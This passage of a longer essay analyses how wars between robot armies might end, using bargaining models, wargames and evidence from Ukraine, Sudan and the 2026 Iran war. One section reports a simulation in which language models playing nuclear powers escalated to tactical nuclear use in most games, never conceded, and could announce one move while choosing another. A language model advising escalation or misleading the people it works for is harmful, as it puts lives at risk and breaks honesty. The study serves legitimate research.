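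That is a tiny fraction of the Russian casualties that Ukraine claimed over the same months. Surrender is not the usual result, and robots can kill people too quickly for them to give up. 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* reports an attack by another brigade in which robots won the position and the soldiers who came to secure it found corpses. Noone describes five Russian infiltrators near Dobropillya who never heard the machines that killed them.

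There is a plausible reason why soldiers might give up sooner against machines. In the example that illustrated Lehmann and Zhukov's account, a soldier fought only if he saw at least a 50 percent chance that enough of his comrades would. If holding out only means wrecking a few cheap vehicles that will be back tomorrow, the value he places on helping his unit might fall from 10 to 8, while the costs of fighting and of giving up stay at 6 and 1. The threshold then rises to

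$$\frac{6-1}{8}=62.5\%,$$

and a soldier who puts the chance at 55 percent stops fighting, although his comrades are as steady as before. The numbers are again invented. He may also see less point in holding out because he cannot frighten the attacker into stopping, which is what defenders usually try to do.

This would make battles between robots and people shorter than the pessimists expect, at least where the people can surrender safely. It fits the square-law example, in which the battle ended sooner when one side could break than when neither could. But it depends on one side being well ahead in its use of robots. In the spring of 2026, according to Defense One, Russia was using its robots mainly for one-way strikes and occasionally to evacuate the wounded, not to take positions. If Russia or some later opponent puts robots in the trenches too, there will be fewer people there whose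 morale can fail, and the fighting will depend more on batteries, signals and factories.

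## Would losing machines bring the two sides to terms?

A government whose robots have no batteries, signal or replacements left still has to decide whether to accept the enemy's terms. Bargaining theory gives a rough way to estimate when it would accept. The two main views of machine war differ on a couple of the numbers in that estimate.

### Room for a deal

Suppose that countries A and B are fighting over a province that is worth 100 to each of them and that they can divide any way they like. Both think A has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it if they fight to the end, which would bring each side losses equivalent to 15. Fighting on is worth 60 − 15 = 45 to A, so A will accept any split that gives it more than 45. Fighting on is worth 40 − 15 = 25 to B, so B will let A have up to 75. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 45 and 75 to war. This is the bargaining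 range that Fearon describes.

If both sides replace their soldiers with cheap machines, the cost of fighting on might fall from 15 to 3. A now holds out for 57 and B offers no more than 63. A deal is still possible, but the range has shrunk from 30 points to 6, which matters as soon as the two sides disagree about who would win:

| Cost to each side | A's chance of winning, according to A | According to B | Least A accepts | Most B offers | Is a deal possible? |
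|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 60% | 45 | 75 | Yes |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 57 | 63 | Yes |
| 15 | 60% | 50% | 45 | 65 | Yes |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 57 | 53 | No |
| 3 | 60% | 58% | 57 | 61 | Yes |

A disagreement of ten points prevents a deal when war is cheap, but not when it is expensive. In the last row, B has learned from a period of fighting between the machines that A is stronger than B thought, so a deal is possible again.

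A deal is possible when the gap between the two sides' estimates of who will win is no larger than their combined costs of fighting. Cheap machines reduce the costs, which makes a deal harder to reach, but battles between machines may also reduce the gap. Whether losing machines brings the two sides to terms depends on which effect is larger. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 80 percent, B puts A's chance at 40 percent, and each month of fighting closes the gap by two points. If the war costs each side 15 percent of the value of what is in dispute, the gap has to fall from 40 points to 30, which takes five months. If it costs each side 3 percent, the gap has to fall to 6, which takes 17 months. Machine battles would have to close the gap more than three times as fast for the cheaper war to end as early. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

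Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the stakes. For a country fighting for its survival, even terrible losses may be small on this scale, so it already bargains much like the countries with costs of 3, which limits how much machines could change its bargaining. Machines would make more difference in a dispute over a minor border, where the prospect of dead soldiers is the main reason to compromise.

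It also matters whether both sides have machines. If only A does, its costs fall to 3 while B's stay at 15. A then demands at least 57, and B will offer up to 65 even if it puts A's chance of winning at 50 percent, so a deal is still possible, on better terms for A. In this example, the risk of war is highest when both countries have low costs.

The gap between the two sides' forecasts may be unusually wide at the start of a war between robot armies. Fearon notes that military analysts with the same information can reach different conclusions about the effects of a new technology. Two general staffs that had never seen robot armies fight would have little to base their forecasts on, and each would also hide its software and factory output from the other.

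### What a broken unit shows, and what a wrecked robot shows

So far A and B have known each other's costs. In practice a government can only guess how much its enemy is prepared to endure. Suppose both agree that A has a 60 percent chance of winning, but B doesn't know whether the war would cost A 15 or only 3. A will settle for 45 if the war would cost it 15, but will insist on 57 if it would cost 3.

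B can play safe by offering 57 and keeping 43. Or it can offer 45, keep 55 if A is bluffing, and face a war if A is not. War is worth 40 to B, less B's own cost $c$. If $q$ is the chance that A really is determined, the low offer is the better gamble when

$$55(1-q)+(40-c)\,q>43,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{12}{15+c}.$$

If B's cost of fighting is 15, it gambles only when it puts the chance that A is determined below 40 percent. If its cost is 3, it gambles when it puts that chance below 67 percent. A government with a lower cost of fighting is more willing to gamble that the other side is bluffing, and it will sometimes be wrong.

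B can revise its view of A by watching how A's soldiers fight. If they hold a hill for a month under heavy losses, B learns that they will endure a great deal and that A's government is willing to sacrifice them. A government that cared little about the hill would probably have pulled them out. If the soldiers break, B learns that A's army is weaker than it looked, and perhaps that A cannot keep fighting for long, whatever its ministers want. In 1917, German commanders learned more about Russia's prospects from regiments that refused to attack than from anything the Provisional Government announced.

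A robot that holds the hill until a drone destroys it gives B much less evidence of its opponent's resolve. A bluffing government and a determined one would both order the last stand, since either would lose only some equipment. B does learn how well the robot shoots, whether its radio link survives jamming and how soon another one arrives, and these facts about strength help to close the gap in the table. But, as Gartzke argues, B learns little about resolve unless the machines were too valuable to lose lightly.

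Weisiger's finding that settlements became more likely as battle deaths accumulated fits this account, although the wars he studied did not involve robots. If governments learned about each other through battle deaths, they would learn slowly in a war with few deaths.

### Threats that cost little

Governments that cannot show resolve in battle can try to show it in other ways. Political scientists call an action a costly signal if a bluffer would be unwilling to take it. Some of these signals, such as mobilising an army, use money or effort at once. Others harm the government only if it backs down, such as a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking.

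*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) argues that sending robots can be a credible threat against some opponents, even though the sender risks little by doing it. The sender's risk only has to be in proportion to what it would lose in the war it threatens. When a strong state moves drones to the border of a weak one, the weak state knows that the strong one would lose very little by attacking, so it has good reason to believe the threat.

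Sterbenz and Trager write that a challenger is ready to fight when $pv-c>0$, where $p$ is its chance of winning, $v$ is the value of the thing in dispute and $c$ is the cost of war. If $p$ is 0.6 and $v$ is 20, the expected gain before costs is 12, so the challenger would be ready to fight a war that costs 3 but not one that costs 15. Because autonomous weapons lower $c$, Sterbenz and Trager expect states that have them to start making threats over small issues they used to leave alone.

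Between equals they expect much less change, because the cost of a war comes mostly from what the enemy can do to a country, and autonomous weapons do not stop an enemy's missiles. If two strong states can still wreck each other's cities, their costs stay close to 15 however cheap their robots are. Mobilising robots would then be far too small a gesture to prove anything, so such states would go on using tripwires, small forces stationed where any attack would kill them and drag their country into the war. As wars put fewer people at risk, deliberately putting people at risk becomes a stronger signal. A government with a robot army might therefore send a few hundred soldiers to the front mainly for the enemy to see.

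The strong state in an unequal contest has a different problem. Its private demands are less convincing because it would easily win and so risks little by making them. Sterbenz and Trager expect it to rely more on its reputation for keeping its word. That can work, but it also gives both sides a reason to refuse a compromise that would make them look soft.

Amy Zegart of Stanford University goes further in *Cheap fights, credible threats*. Her survey of 259 foreign military officers found that expensive signals were less convincing than theorists had assumed. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she thinks a country may show resolve better with drones than with ground troops, because it can keep a cheap campaign going for a long time. An officer's survey answer is weak evidence of what a cabinet would do in a crisis,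 but the argument is reasonable. A weak opponent that expects the drones to keep coming for ten years may well give in. But if both countries can afford to fight for ten years, neither has much reason to stop first.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) explores another possibility with a mathematical model of "burning money," the economists' term for spending conspicuously just to prove a point. In the model, a defending state commits in advance to a rule for how much it will burn, while remaining free to fight or back down. This improves the defender's position and makes war less likely. A government could set the rule by law, in a prepared plan or in an algorithm. Sterbenz and Trager remark that no political leader has ever been willing to burn money directly. Sending robots to certain destruction on a published schedule would come fairly close. However, the model covers threats made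 before a war, and the tactic might not work once both sides are losing robots every day anyway.

### A peace that the loser can undo

Two governments that agree about their strength and resolve may still fail to make peace if one of them will soon be stronger. How fast each side can rebuild therefore matters a great deal, and a government can probably rebuild a force of machines faster than an army of trained soldiers.

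Suppose the province yields 10 a year for ten years, again 100 in total. A has just destroyed most of B's robots and would have an 80 percent chance of winning if it kept fighting now. B needs $n$ years to rebuild, after which A's chance would be only 40 percent. B can promise to respect a settlement for the full ten years, but A has no way to enforce the promise.

The best A can hope for from peace is to hold the whole province until B is ready, which is worth $10n$. After that, B would let A keep 40 percent of what remains, plus B's own cost of fighting, $c$, since B would rather give up that much more than go to war. Pressing on now is worth $80-c$ to A. So a peace can satisfy A only if

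$$10n+0.4(100-10n)+c\ \ge\ 80-c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad 6n+2c\ge 40.$$

With costs of 15, A stops fighting only if B would need at least 20 months to rebuild. With costs of 3, B would have to need at least five years and eight months. In a war between cheap, quickly replaced armies, costs are too low and rebuilding is too fast for A to stop, even though both sides know the exact situation.

The example assumes that A's victory would settle the dispute for good. If B can build a new force after losing, A gains less by fighting on and has less reason to refuse terms. The dispute could then continue through repeated rounds of fighting, which is closer to the frequent but indecisive conflict that Gartzke predicts.

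Schwartz and colleagues report that Ukraine claimed it would make up to 4 million drones in 2025, or about 333,000 a month. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) expects production of cheap, precise weapons to keep accelerating. This is partly because of Jevons's paradox, in which people often end up spending more in total on something when it becomes cheaper to use. He also cites the Red Queen effect, in which each side has to keep improving just to stay level with the other.

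Negotiators can try to solve the problem with a peace treaty that limits what the loser may build. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles capped the German army at 100,000 men, but Germany evaded the limit in secret and openly reintroduced conscription in 1935. Limits on machines could be harder to agree and to police. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that drones, most of which still have human pilots, are at least visible, as are their factories. It predicts that autonomy will make verification much harder. An inspector who counts the drones in a warehouse cannot easily tell what software they will be running next year.

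A limit may also favour one side. Schwartz and colleagues credit drones with helping Ukraine hold off Russia, which has far more soldiers. A ceasefire that capped both sides' drones at the same number would weaken Ukraine more than Russia, so Ukraine would have good reason to refuse it.

### Do casualties turn the public against a war?

The arithmetic so far rests on the assumption that losing machines hurts a government much less than losing soldiers. For democracies, the usual reason for thinking so is public opinion. In the early 1970s, John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. By that rule, if machines reduced a war's casualties from 100,000 to 1,000, support would be about 30 points higher. Very low casualties have been possible for some time. Sterbenz and Trager point out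 that no pilots died in the 568 drone strikes that the United States carried out between 2002 and 2015.

Later research by Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler on American opinion during the Iraq war found that casualties did not automatically reduce support. People would tolerate them if they expected the war to succeed. On this view, casualties turn the public against a war partly because people take them as a sign that it is going badly. News footage of destroyed robots could be such a sign too, even with no deaths to mourn. The war in Afghanistan can support either explanation, that casualties themselves matter or that expectations of success do. From 2015 to 2020 fewer than 20 Americans a year died in combat there and the war went on, but the United States then left without any rise in casualties.

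Public support for an attack also depends on who dies. In survey experiments that James Igoe Walsh published in 2015, Americans were more willing to support an attack that spared American troops and less willing to support one that killed civilians. A government that relied on machines would gain support by sparing its troops but could lose support if its attacks killed civilians.

Nearly all this research is about Americans. An exception is the dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, submitted to RAND's graduate school in August 2023 and published by RAND in July 2026. It surveyed Russians about a proposed military intervention and found that using robots made no statistically significant difference to their support. Moral arguments affected their support most. This counts against the idea that a public will back almost any war once machines do the fighting, at least in Russia and in that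 scenario. But the survey could have missed a modest effect, and Russians may also be careful about what they tell a researcher on this subject. The survey also asked about starting a war, before anyone had died, while the pessimists' claim is mainly about a war's third or fourth year.

The rest of the dissertation models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving an attacker's prospects, lowering the economic cost of fighting, or raising the political benefits. Each effect is marginal and uncertain. The dissertation advises the United States to make its promise to defend the third country more believable by using the technology to improve its chance of winning and make mobilisation cheaper, rather than to make fighting cheaper.

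This advice is slightly at odds with Fearon's arithmetic, in which a better chance of winning moves the bargaining range but does not close it. If A's chance rises from 60 to 75 percent and everyone knows it, A gets better terms. A stronger attacker is more dangerous when the other side has not noticed the change, or when the victim is a third country that nobody is offering to share.

### Drones and the length of recent wars

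Most studies of recent conflicts find that drones prolong them, but none of these wars was fought between machine forces. Arab Center Washington DC's *How Drone Warfare Prolongs Conflicts in South-West Asia and North Africa* attributes this to drones keeping the weaker side in the fight. In Sudan, where the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have both used drones heavily, drone strikes killed more than 1,000 civilians between January and May 2026. The army intercepted only about 13 percent of drone attacks and the Rapid Support Forces 2.3 percent. Brendon Cannon, who has studied armed drones in sub-Saharan Africa, finds that they rarely deliver victory, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing*.

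Helping the weaker side should not by itself lengthen a war. If drones cut side A's chance of winning from 80 percent to 50, the range of deals both sides would accept moves towards side B, but a deal is as possible as before. If the war does last longer, something else must be preventing a deal. The stronger side may be slow to accept that its advantage has gone. The foreign governments that supply the drones may also have little reason to settle, as Small Wars Journal describes.

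A stalemate can also lead to a truce, as it did in Libya. In 2019 Khalifa Haftar, who controlled eastern Libya, tried to take Tripoli. Turkey sent drones and other equipment to the government there, which stopped him and retook the town he had used as his forward base. The two sides signed a ceasefire in October 2020. Azerbaijan's quick victory over Armenian forces the same year is the better-known exception.

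It is also uncertain whether drones make wars longer. Rebels and governments look for drones when they expect to go on fighting, and foreign sponsors tend to send them to the side that would otherwise lose. Some of the wars with many drones would have been long even without them.

### The 2026 war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The two sides have fought largely with aircraft, missiles and drones rather than ground armies, so few American soldiers have been in a position to break. This is the main reason to compare the war with one fought by machines. But crewed aircraft carried out many of the attacks, and the war has killed thousands of people, most of them in Iran, Lebanon and Yemen. Counts of the dead in Iran alone range from about 3,400 to more than 7,600.

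At least 13 American service members died in the first 40 days. Despite these low casualties, the United States was under pressure to stop within weeks. Iran used drones against oil tankers and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the Arab Center reports that the Trump administration worried about the political effect of rising petrol prices. Iran's Shahed drones may cost as little as $7,000 each, whereas a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. The war's costs to the United States were economic and came from what Iran could still reach, much as Sterbenz and Trager would expect. Iran's government kept fighting even after attacks killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

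Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad then failed, and the United States blockaded Iran by sea. In June the two governments reached a memorandum of understanding, which a US official read out to reporters on the 17th. According to Arab News' *FULL TEXT* (2026), the memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations on all fronts". The Arab Center thought its terms heavily favoured Iran.

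The terms of the US-Iran memorandum look like an attempt to manage a commitment problem. Global Times' *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026) reports that the two sides gave themselves 60 days, which they could extend, to reach a final agreement. The United States would lift the blockade within 30 days but withdraw its forces from around Iran only after the final agreement. Iran would let commercial ships through free of charge for only 60 days. Each government kept the means to hurt the other in case the other cheated, so each could expect the other to use them.

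The fighting resumed on 8 July. Two days later President Trump said that the ceasefire was over but talks would continue, and Iran's chief negotiator spoke of "all-out defence" if the Americans betrayed the deal (The Straits Times' *Trump* (2026)). In mid-August Iran threatened a new offensive, and Trump refused to extend the agreement even as his administration reportedly opened back-channel talks (The Irish Times' *Iran threatens new offensive while Trump rules out extending ceasefire deal* (2026)). In early December, more than nine months after the first strikes, neither the war nor the crisis in the strait had ended.

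This war is weak evidence for the pessimists. One side has lost few lives and the war has dragged on through a failed ceasefire, but it is also about Iran's nuclear programme, which the memorandum was supposed to bring back to negotiation. A country that might one day have a nuclear weapon is the standard example of an enemy whose promises are hard to trust because it may become stronger later. That problem would have existed even if the United States had sent half a million soldiers.

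## Would the fighting spread to civilians, factories or nuclear weapons?

In 2026 Iran hurt the United States by blocking oil shipments, without defeating American forces. The pessimists expect attackers in wars between machines to do something similar, turning from the enemy's robots to its cities, factories, power stations, leaders or drone operators. The robots' lack of fear would be only part of the reason.

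| Step towards a wider war | What drives it |
|---|---|
| Neither army gives way | Partly missing fear, though frightened soldiers also held the trenches of the First World War for years |
| Destroying the enemy's force costs him little | Cheap machines |
| Attackers go for factories, power and operators | Machines that are quick to replace |
| Attackers go for civilians | A war that neither side can win or is willing to lose |

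### Factories, power stations and operators

To return to an invented example, a force of 10,000 robots that loses 1,500 a month and receives 1,300 new ones will last 50 months. If the enemy halves production by bombing factories, the force will last only about 12 months:

$$\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}500-650}\approx 11.8.$$

To get the same result at the front, the enemy would have to destroy 2,150 robots a month, 43 percent more than before. The closer production comes to matching losses, the more useful a factory raid becomes compared with a battle, no matter how much risk the robots are programmed to accept.

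Ukraine and Russia already attack each other's weapons factories. In April 2024 Ukrainian drones flew more than 1,000 kilometres to attack the industrial zone at Yelabuga, where Russia builds long-range attack drones. They hit a hostel and injured about a dozen people. A weapons factory is a lawful target, but its workers live nearby. Ukraine has spread its own drone production over many workshops, so Russia would have to bomb towns to stop it, and even that may not work, as the Allies found in Germany in the Second World War.

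An army that runs on batteries also gives its enemy a military reason to attack the power stations that supply hospitals and homes. But failure at the front was enough of a motive for Russia, which began its campaign against Ukraine's power grid in October 2022, when its army was retreating and soldiers still did most of the fighting on both sides.

Some of the most important factories may be in countries that are not at war. Vision of Humanity reports that China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, and that it has tightened its export controls on rare earth minerals since 2025. A country whose enemy depends on those magnets could not bomb the factories that make them without bringing China into the war. It would more likely press China to stop the exports, or try to intercept them.

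Killing robot operators near the front is no more of an escalation than killing infantry, because the operators are soldiers too. The Russian drone unit Rubikon became known partly for hunting Ukrainian drone crews. Killing operators much further away can be a greater escalation. An enemy who wanted to kill the crews flying American drones over Pakistan would have had to strike Nevada. If software replaced the operators, an enemy would have no crews to hunt, and factories and leaders would be the obvious remaining targets. But killing leaders does not reliably end a war. Iran's government fought on after the death of Ali Khamenei.

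Machines might make war less cruel in one respect. When a country's strength depended on its people, victors sometimes expelled or killed them so that the enemy could not recover. Gartzke thinks this motive would weaken if military strength depended on factories instead.

### Civilians in wars of attrition

The best evidence that stalemate leads to attacks on civilians comes from the political scientist Alexander Downes. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), he names two main causes of such attacks. One is the intention to annex land, which gives an invader a reason to kill or drive out the inhabitants. The other is desperation in a long and costly war of attrition, when a government attacks enemy civilians in the hope of forcing a surrender and saving its own soldiers' lives.

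Downes tested this on data he collected about wars between states from 1816 to 2003. According to a Carnegie Council review of his later book, his term "civilian victimization" covers more than direct attacks, so it includes methods such as starving a population with a blockade. Other statistical work on wars between states also links attrition, long wars and expansive war aims to more civilian deaths, and finds no evidence that democracies or countries that have signed treaties protecting civilians kill fewer.

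Robots would weaken one part of desperation, the wish to save soldiers' lives, so a government losing machines would lack one of the reasons the Americans had for burning Japan's cities. It would still want to win a deadlocked war, but perhaps not desperately. The pessimists expect machine wars to drag on because they are cheap, whereas Downes argues that governments turn on civilians because a long war has become very expensive. Both could happen in the same war if it began cheaply and later exhausted one side's money and industry, or if only one side had robots and the other was losing people.

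The data have weaknesses. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War*, another review, points out that nobody knows to the nearest million how many civilians died in the First World War. The reviewer also objects that Downes treats "civilian" and "noncombatant" as synonyms, although army doctors are noncombatants and some civilians fight. Robots would blur this line further, because a civilian contractor might write the software that chooses targets. Still, the reviewer accepts Downes's basic claim that governments have targeted civilians in modern wars.

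Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Governments tend to fight wars of attrition over high stakes, which could by themselves make them more ruthless. Attacks on civilians may also harden the enemy's resolve and so help create the deadlock.

Costalli, Moro and Ruggeri offer a different explanation in *The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization*, based on Italy between 1943 and 1945. They argue that occupying troops are most dangerous to civilians when the front line is moving, because the troops then have poor information and unreliable supplies and feel vulnerable. A moving front is nearly the opposite of a stalemate, but both accounts could be true, because theirs explains violence by an occupier fighting partisans, not a government's decision to bomb or starve a country. A robot on occupation duty would not fear an ambush, but it might have just as little information about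 who was a partisan.

### When a drone is the only casualty

Governments also escalate out of anger, and this danger may be smaller when they lose machines instead of people. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the absence of a crew explains such differences. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response to a crisis between two invented countries. In every game, a missile brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that it was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed aircraft and that all four people on board had died.

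All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. An army colonel on one of the teams that lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew.

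Seven teams is a very small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

These experiments covered one incident before a war, with American participants and no enemy team to react. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that repeated attacks on a country's drones could bring a stronger response, especially if it has few drones. In another wargame, he found that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone because they expect little retaliation.

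His results also support Gartzke's claim that destroying machines puts little pressure on a government. One player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset".

Lin-Greenberg's later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), concludes that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to grow. However, CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, a review by an American defence research centre, warns that leaders may be more willing to escalate deliberately when they risk no crew. It adds that countries could also escalate by mistake because they have not yet agreed on how to treat uncrewed systems. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone would have broken a US–Russian agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

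### A wargame that ended in a missile attack

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a longer wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players acted out a future crisis between China on one side and the United States and its allies on the other, in which everyone used many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, describes the moves:

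1. The United States launched a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier. American and Japanese warships then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with their missile defences on fully automatic settings.
2. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
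4. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
5. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

The American team said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had gone on.

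China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk because nobody would die. The risk was low at first, but the losses added up until the other side responded by killing people. This escalation did not depend on robots refusing to retreat. It fits Lin-Greenberg's warning about repeated attacks better than it fits his main result.

RAND argues that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. China's position in RAND's wargame was closer to the second arrangement. The first is more cautious, but it left the Americans and Japanese reacting to Chinese moves. RAND also found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, and that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. Machines would probably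 be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. This was one game, and other players might have behaved differently.

### Would a losing side threaten nuclear war?

A leader may be most tempted to use nuclear weapons when his army is falling apart. In September 2022, after Russian troops fled much of the Kharkiv region, President Putin said that he would use all available means to defend Russian territory and that he was not bluffing. American officials reportedly feared that he might use a battlefield nuclear weapon if his lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

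Robots do not flee, so a leader with a robot army might never face such a moment. If he were losing machines gradually, he would have months to look for a deal. But he could also see defeat coming and start making nuclear threats while he still had an army to back them up. The end could also be sudden, since jamming could stop a robot force in minutes.

Jamming and other attacks on communications carry a separate risk of nuclear escalation. The quickest way to stop a remotely piloted army might be to disable the satellites it depends on. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, warned in 2018 that some command and warning systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attack meant to win a conventional battle could therefore look like preparation for a nuclear first strike.

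### Language models in a nuclear crisis

No nuclear power has yet lost a robot army, so researchers have to rely on simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One superpower had more nuclear warheads and the other had far more troops. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21.

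Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they would do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

| Result | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Games with tactical nuclear use | 95% |
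| Games with threats of strategic nuclear attack | 76% |
| All-out nuclear attacks | 3, two of them caused by simulated accidents |
| Opponent de-escalated after a nuclear-level move, including threats | 25% of cases |
| A model chose one of the eight concessions | Never |
| A model chose to return its forces to their starting positions | 45 times, or 6.9% of choices |

The models sometimes became less violent, but none offered even a symbolic concession in any game, including when it was losing badly.

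The rules help to explain this. The side that chose the more escalatory action immediately gained territory, and a big enough lead in territory won the game. The score did not count dead civilians. The instructions also pushed the models towards force. In one scenario they said that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that the side striking first would probably survive.

The rules do not fully explain the results, because the models behaved very differently under the same rules. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four against the other models. When two copies of it played each other for 40 turns, neither went beyond nuclear signalling. Even at its most restrained, though, it made no concessions. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, often by escalating sharply near the end.

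A government that can calculate when its robots will run out has something like a deadline, and on this evidence it might take its biggest risks just before then. However, Payne could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of the scenario, and some scenarios with deadlines also threatened the player's government with destruction.

Real leaders have made concessions in nuclear crises. In 1962 Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Payne suggests that intense fear influenced both men, and that language models may treat nuclear weapons more casually because they do not feel fear. If he is right, fear among leaders may prevent more deaths than fear among soldiers. But he did not run the same games with people, so he could not show that fear explains the difference. The models may also have learned from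 Cold War writing on strategy to treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, did compare people with language models, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China played by 107 national security experts and by simulated players. Payne reports that its models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. His 95 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons.

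Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. He does not think anyone proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects armed forces to use them more for choosing targets and assessing escalation. His simulations are better evidence of what a language model might advise a government to do than of what a president losing a robot army would do.

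## Who can surrender or stop a machine force?

A leader who decides to make concessions still has to carry them out. When Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962, his officers obeyed, and Soviet sailors uncovered the missiles on the decks of their ships so that Americans could count them from the air. A negotiated end to a war needs someone with the authority to stop the forces, a way to reach every unit, a way for the enemy to check compliance, and protection for people who surrender.

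The armistice of 11 November 1918 met these needs fairly well. The German delegates signed soon after five in the morning, with their government's permission. The fighting stopped at eleven, leaving about six hours to tell the troops. Germany agreed to hand over 5,000 artillery pieces and 25,000 machine guns, which the Allies could count, and its soldiers could march home. Even so, around 2,700 men died on the last day.

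### What a local surrender does

In April 1865 the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, wanted General Joseph Johnston to escape with his mounted troops and keep fighting. Johnston instead surrendered almost 90,000 men across several states, and the other Confederate armies gave up within about two months. In 1945 the SS general Karl Wolff negotiated secretly with American intelligence, and the German forces in Italy stopped fighting six days before Germany did.

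Surrenders like these save lives on both sides, so armies have a practical reason to accept them, as Sparrow points out in *Twenty seconds to comply* (2015). A surrender also brings officers from the two sides into contact and leaves the winner with prisoners.

A robot unit that fights until the enemy has destroyed it does none of this. It has no officer who can walk across with a white flag, and nobody to capture. A programmer could tell the robots to switch themselves off once their position was hopeless, which would still spare the enemy's soldiers. But their owner would gain nothing and the enemy would capture the equipment, so he has little reason to want such a rule. A general in charge of robots could still stop them all, as Johnston did. But a machine force lacks the junior officers who, as in Germany in 1918, can stop a small part of a war without asking anyone.

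That leaves the decision to governments, and no law obliges them to end a war. *From Treaties to Tweets*, by Blank and Richemond-Barak, argues that governments have largely replaced peace treaties with one-sided announcements, and that this helps conflicts continue at a low level. In August 2021, for example, President Biden announced the end of the war in Afghanistan but kept the option of striking targets there from a distance. Blank and Richemond-Barak want wars to end more formally, though they accept that formality cannot stop a war that one side still finds more useful than peace. Formality would be useful with machine forces because the enemy cannot learn from a general announcement which weapons will stop or when.

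### Prisoners as a bargaining matter

Disputes over prisoners can delay the end of a war. Truce talks in Korea began in July 1951, and by the following spring the two sides had settled most of the other terms. They then argued about prisoners for more than a year. China and North Korea wanted all their men back, as the Geneva Convention of 1949 seemed to require. The United States refused to return anyone by force, and at first only about 70,000 of the roughly 170,000 prisoners and interned civilians agreed to go back. Under the armistice of July 1953, a commission of neutral states took custody of those who were still unwilling. About 45 percent of American casualties came after the talks had begun.

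The prisoners may not have caused all of that delay. Stalin seems to have been content to let the war tie the Americans down, and the deadlock broke within weeks of his death in March 1953.

Prisoners can also push a government towards a settlement. North Vietnam held nearly 600 Americans, most of them aircrew, and the Paris agreement of January 1973 tied their return to the withdrawal of the last American troops. The prisoners were few compared with the 58,000 American dead, but their families had made them a national cause. If the United States had bombed North Vietnam with drones, Hanoi would have captured wreckage instead of aircrew. Iran captured a nearly intact American stealth drone in 2011 and refused President Obama's request to return it. The United States made no concession to get it back.

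Russia and Ukraine have exchanged prisoners even when they could agree on little else. In May 2025 they held their first direct talks in three years, in Istanbul. They did not agree on a ceasefire, but they arranged to exchange 1,000 prisoners each and did so within ten days. In June they agreed to exchange the badly wounded, the youngest soldiers and thousands of bodies. Ukraine calls the Russians it holds its "exchange fund", and the prospect of an exchange gives its soldiers a reason to take prisoners instead of killing them. However, the exchanges have gone on for years without producing a settlement, and some of the men who go home can fight again.

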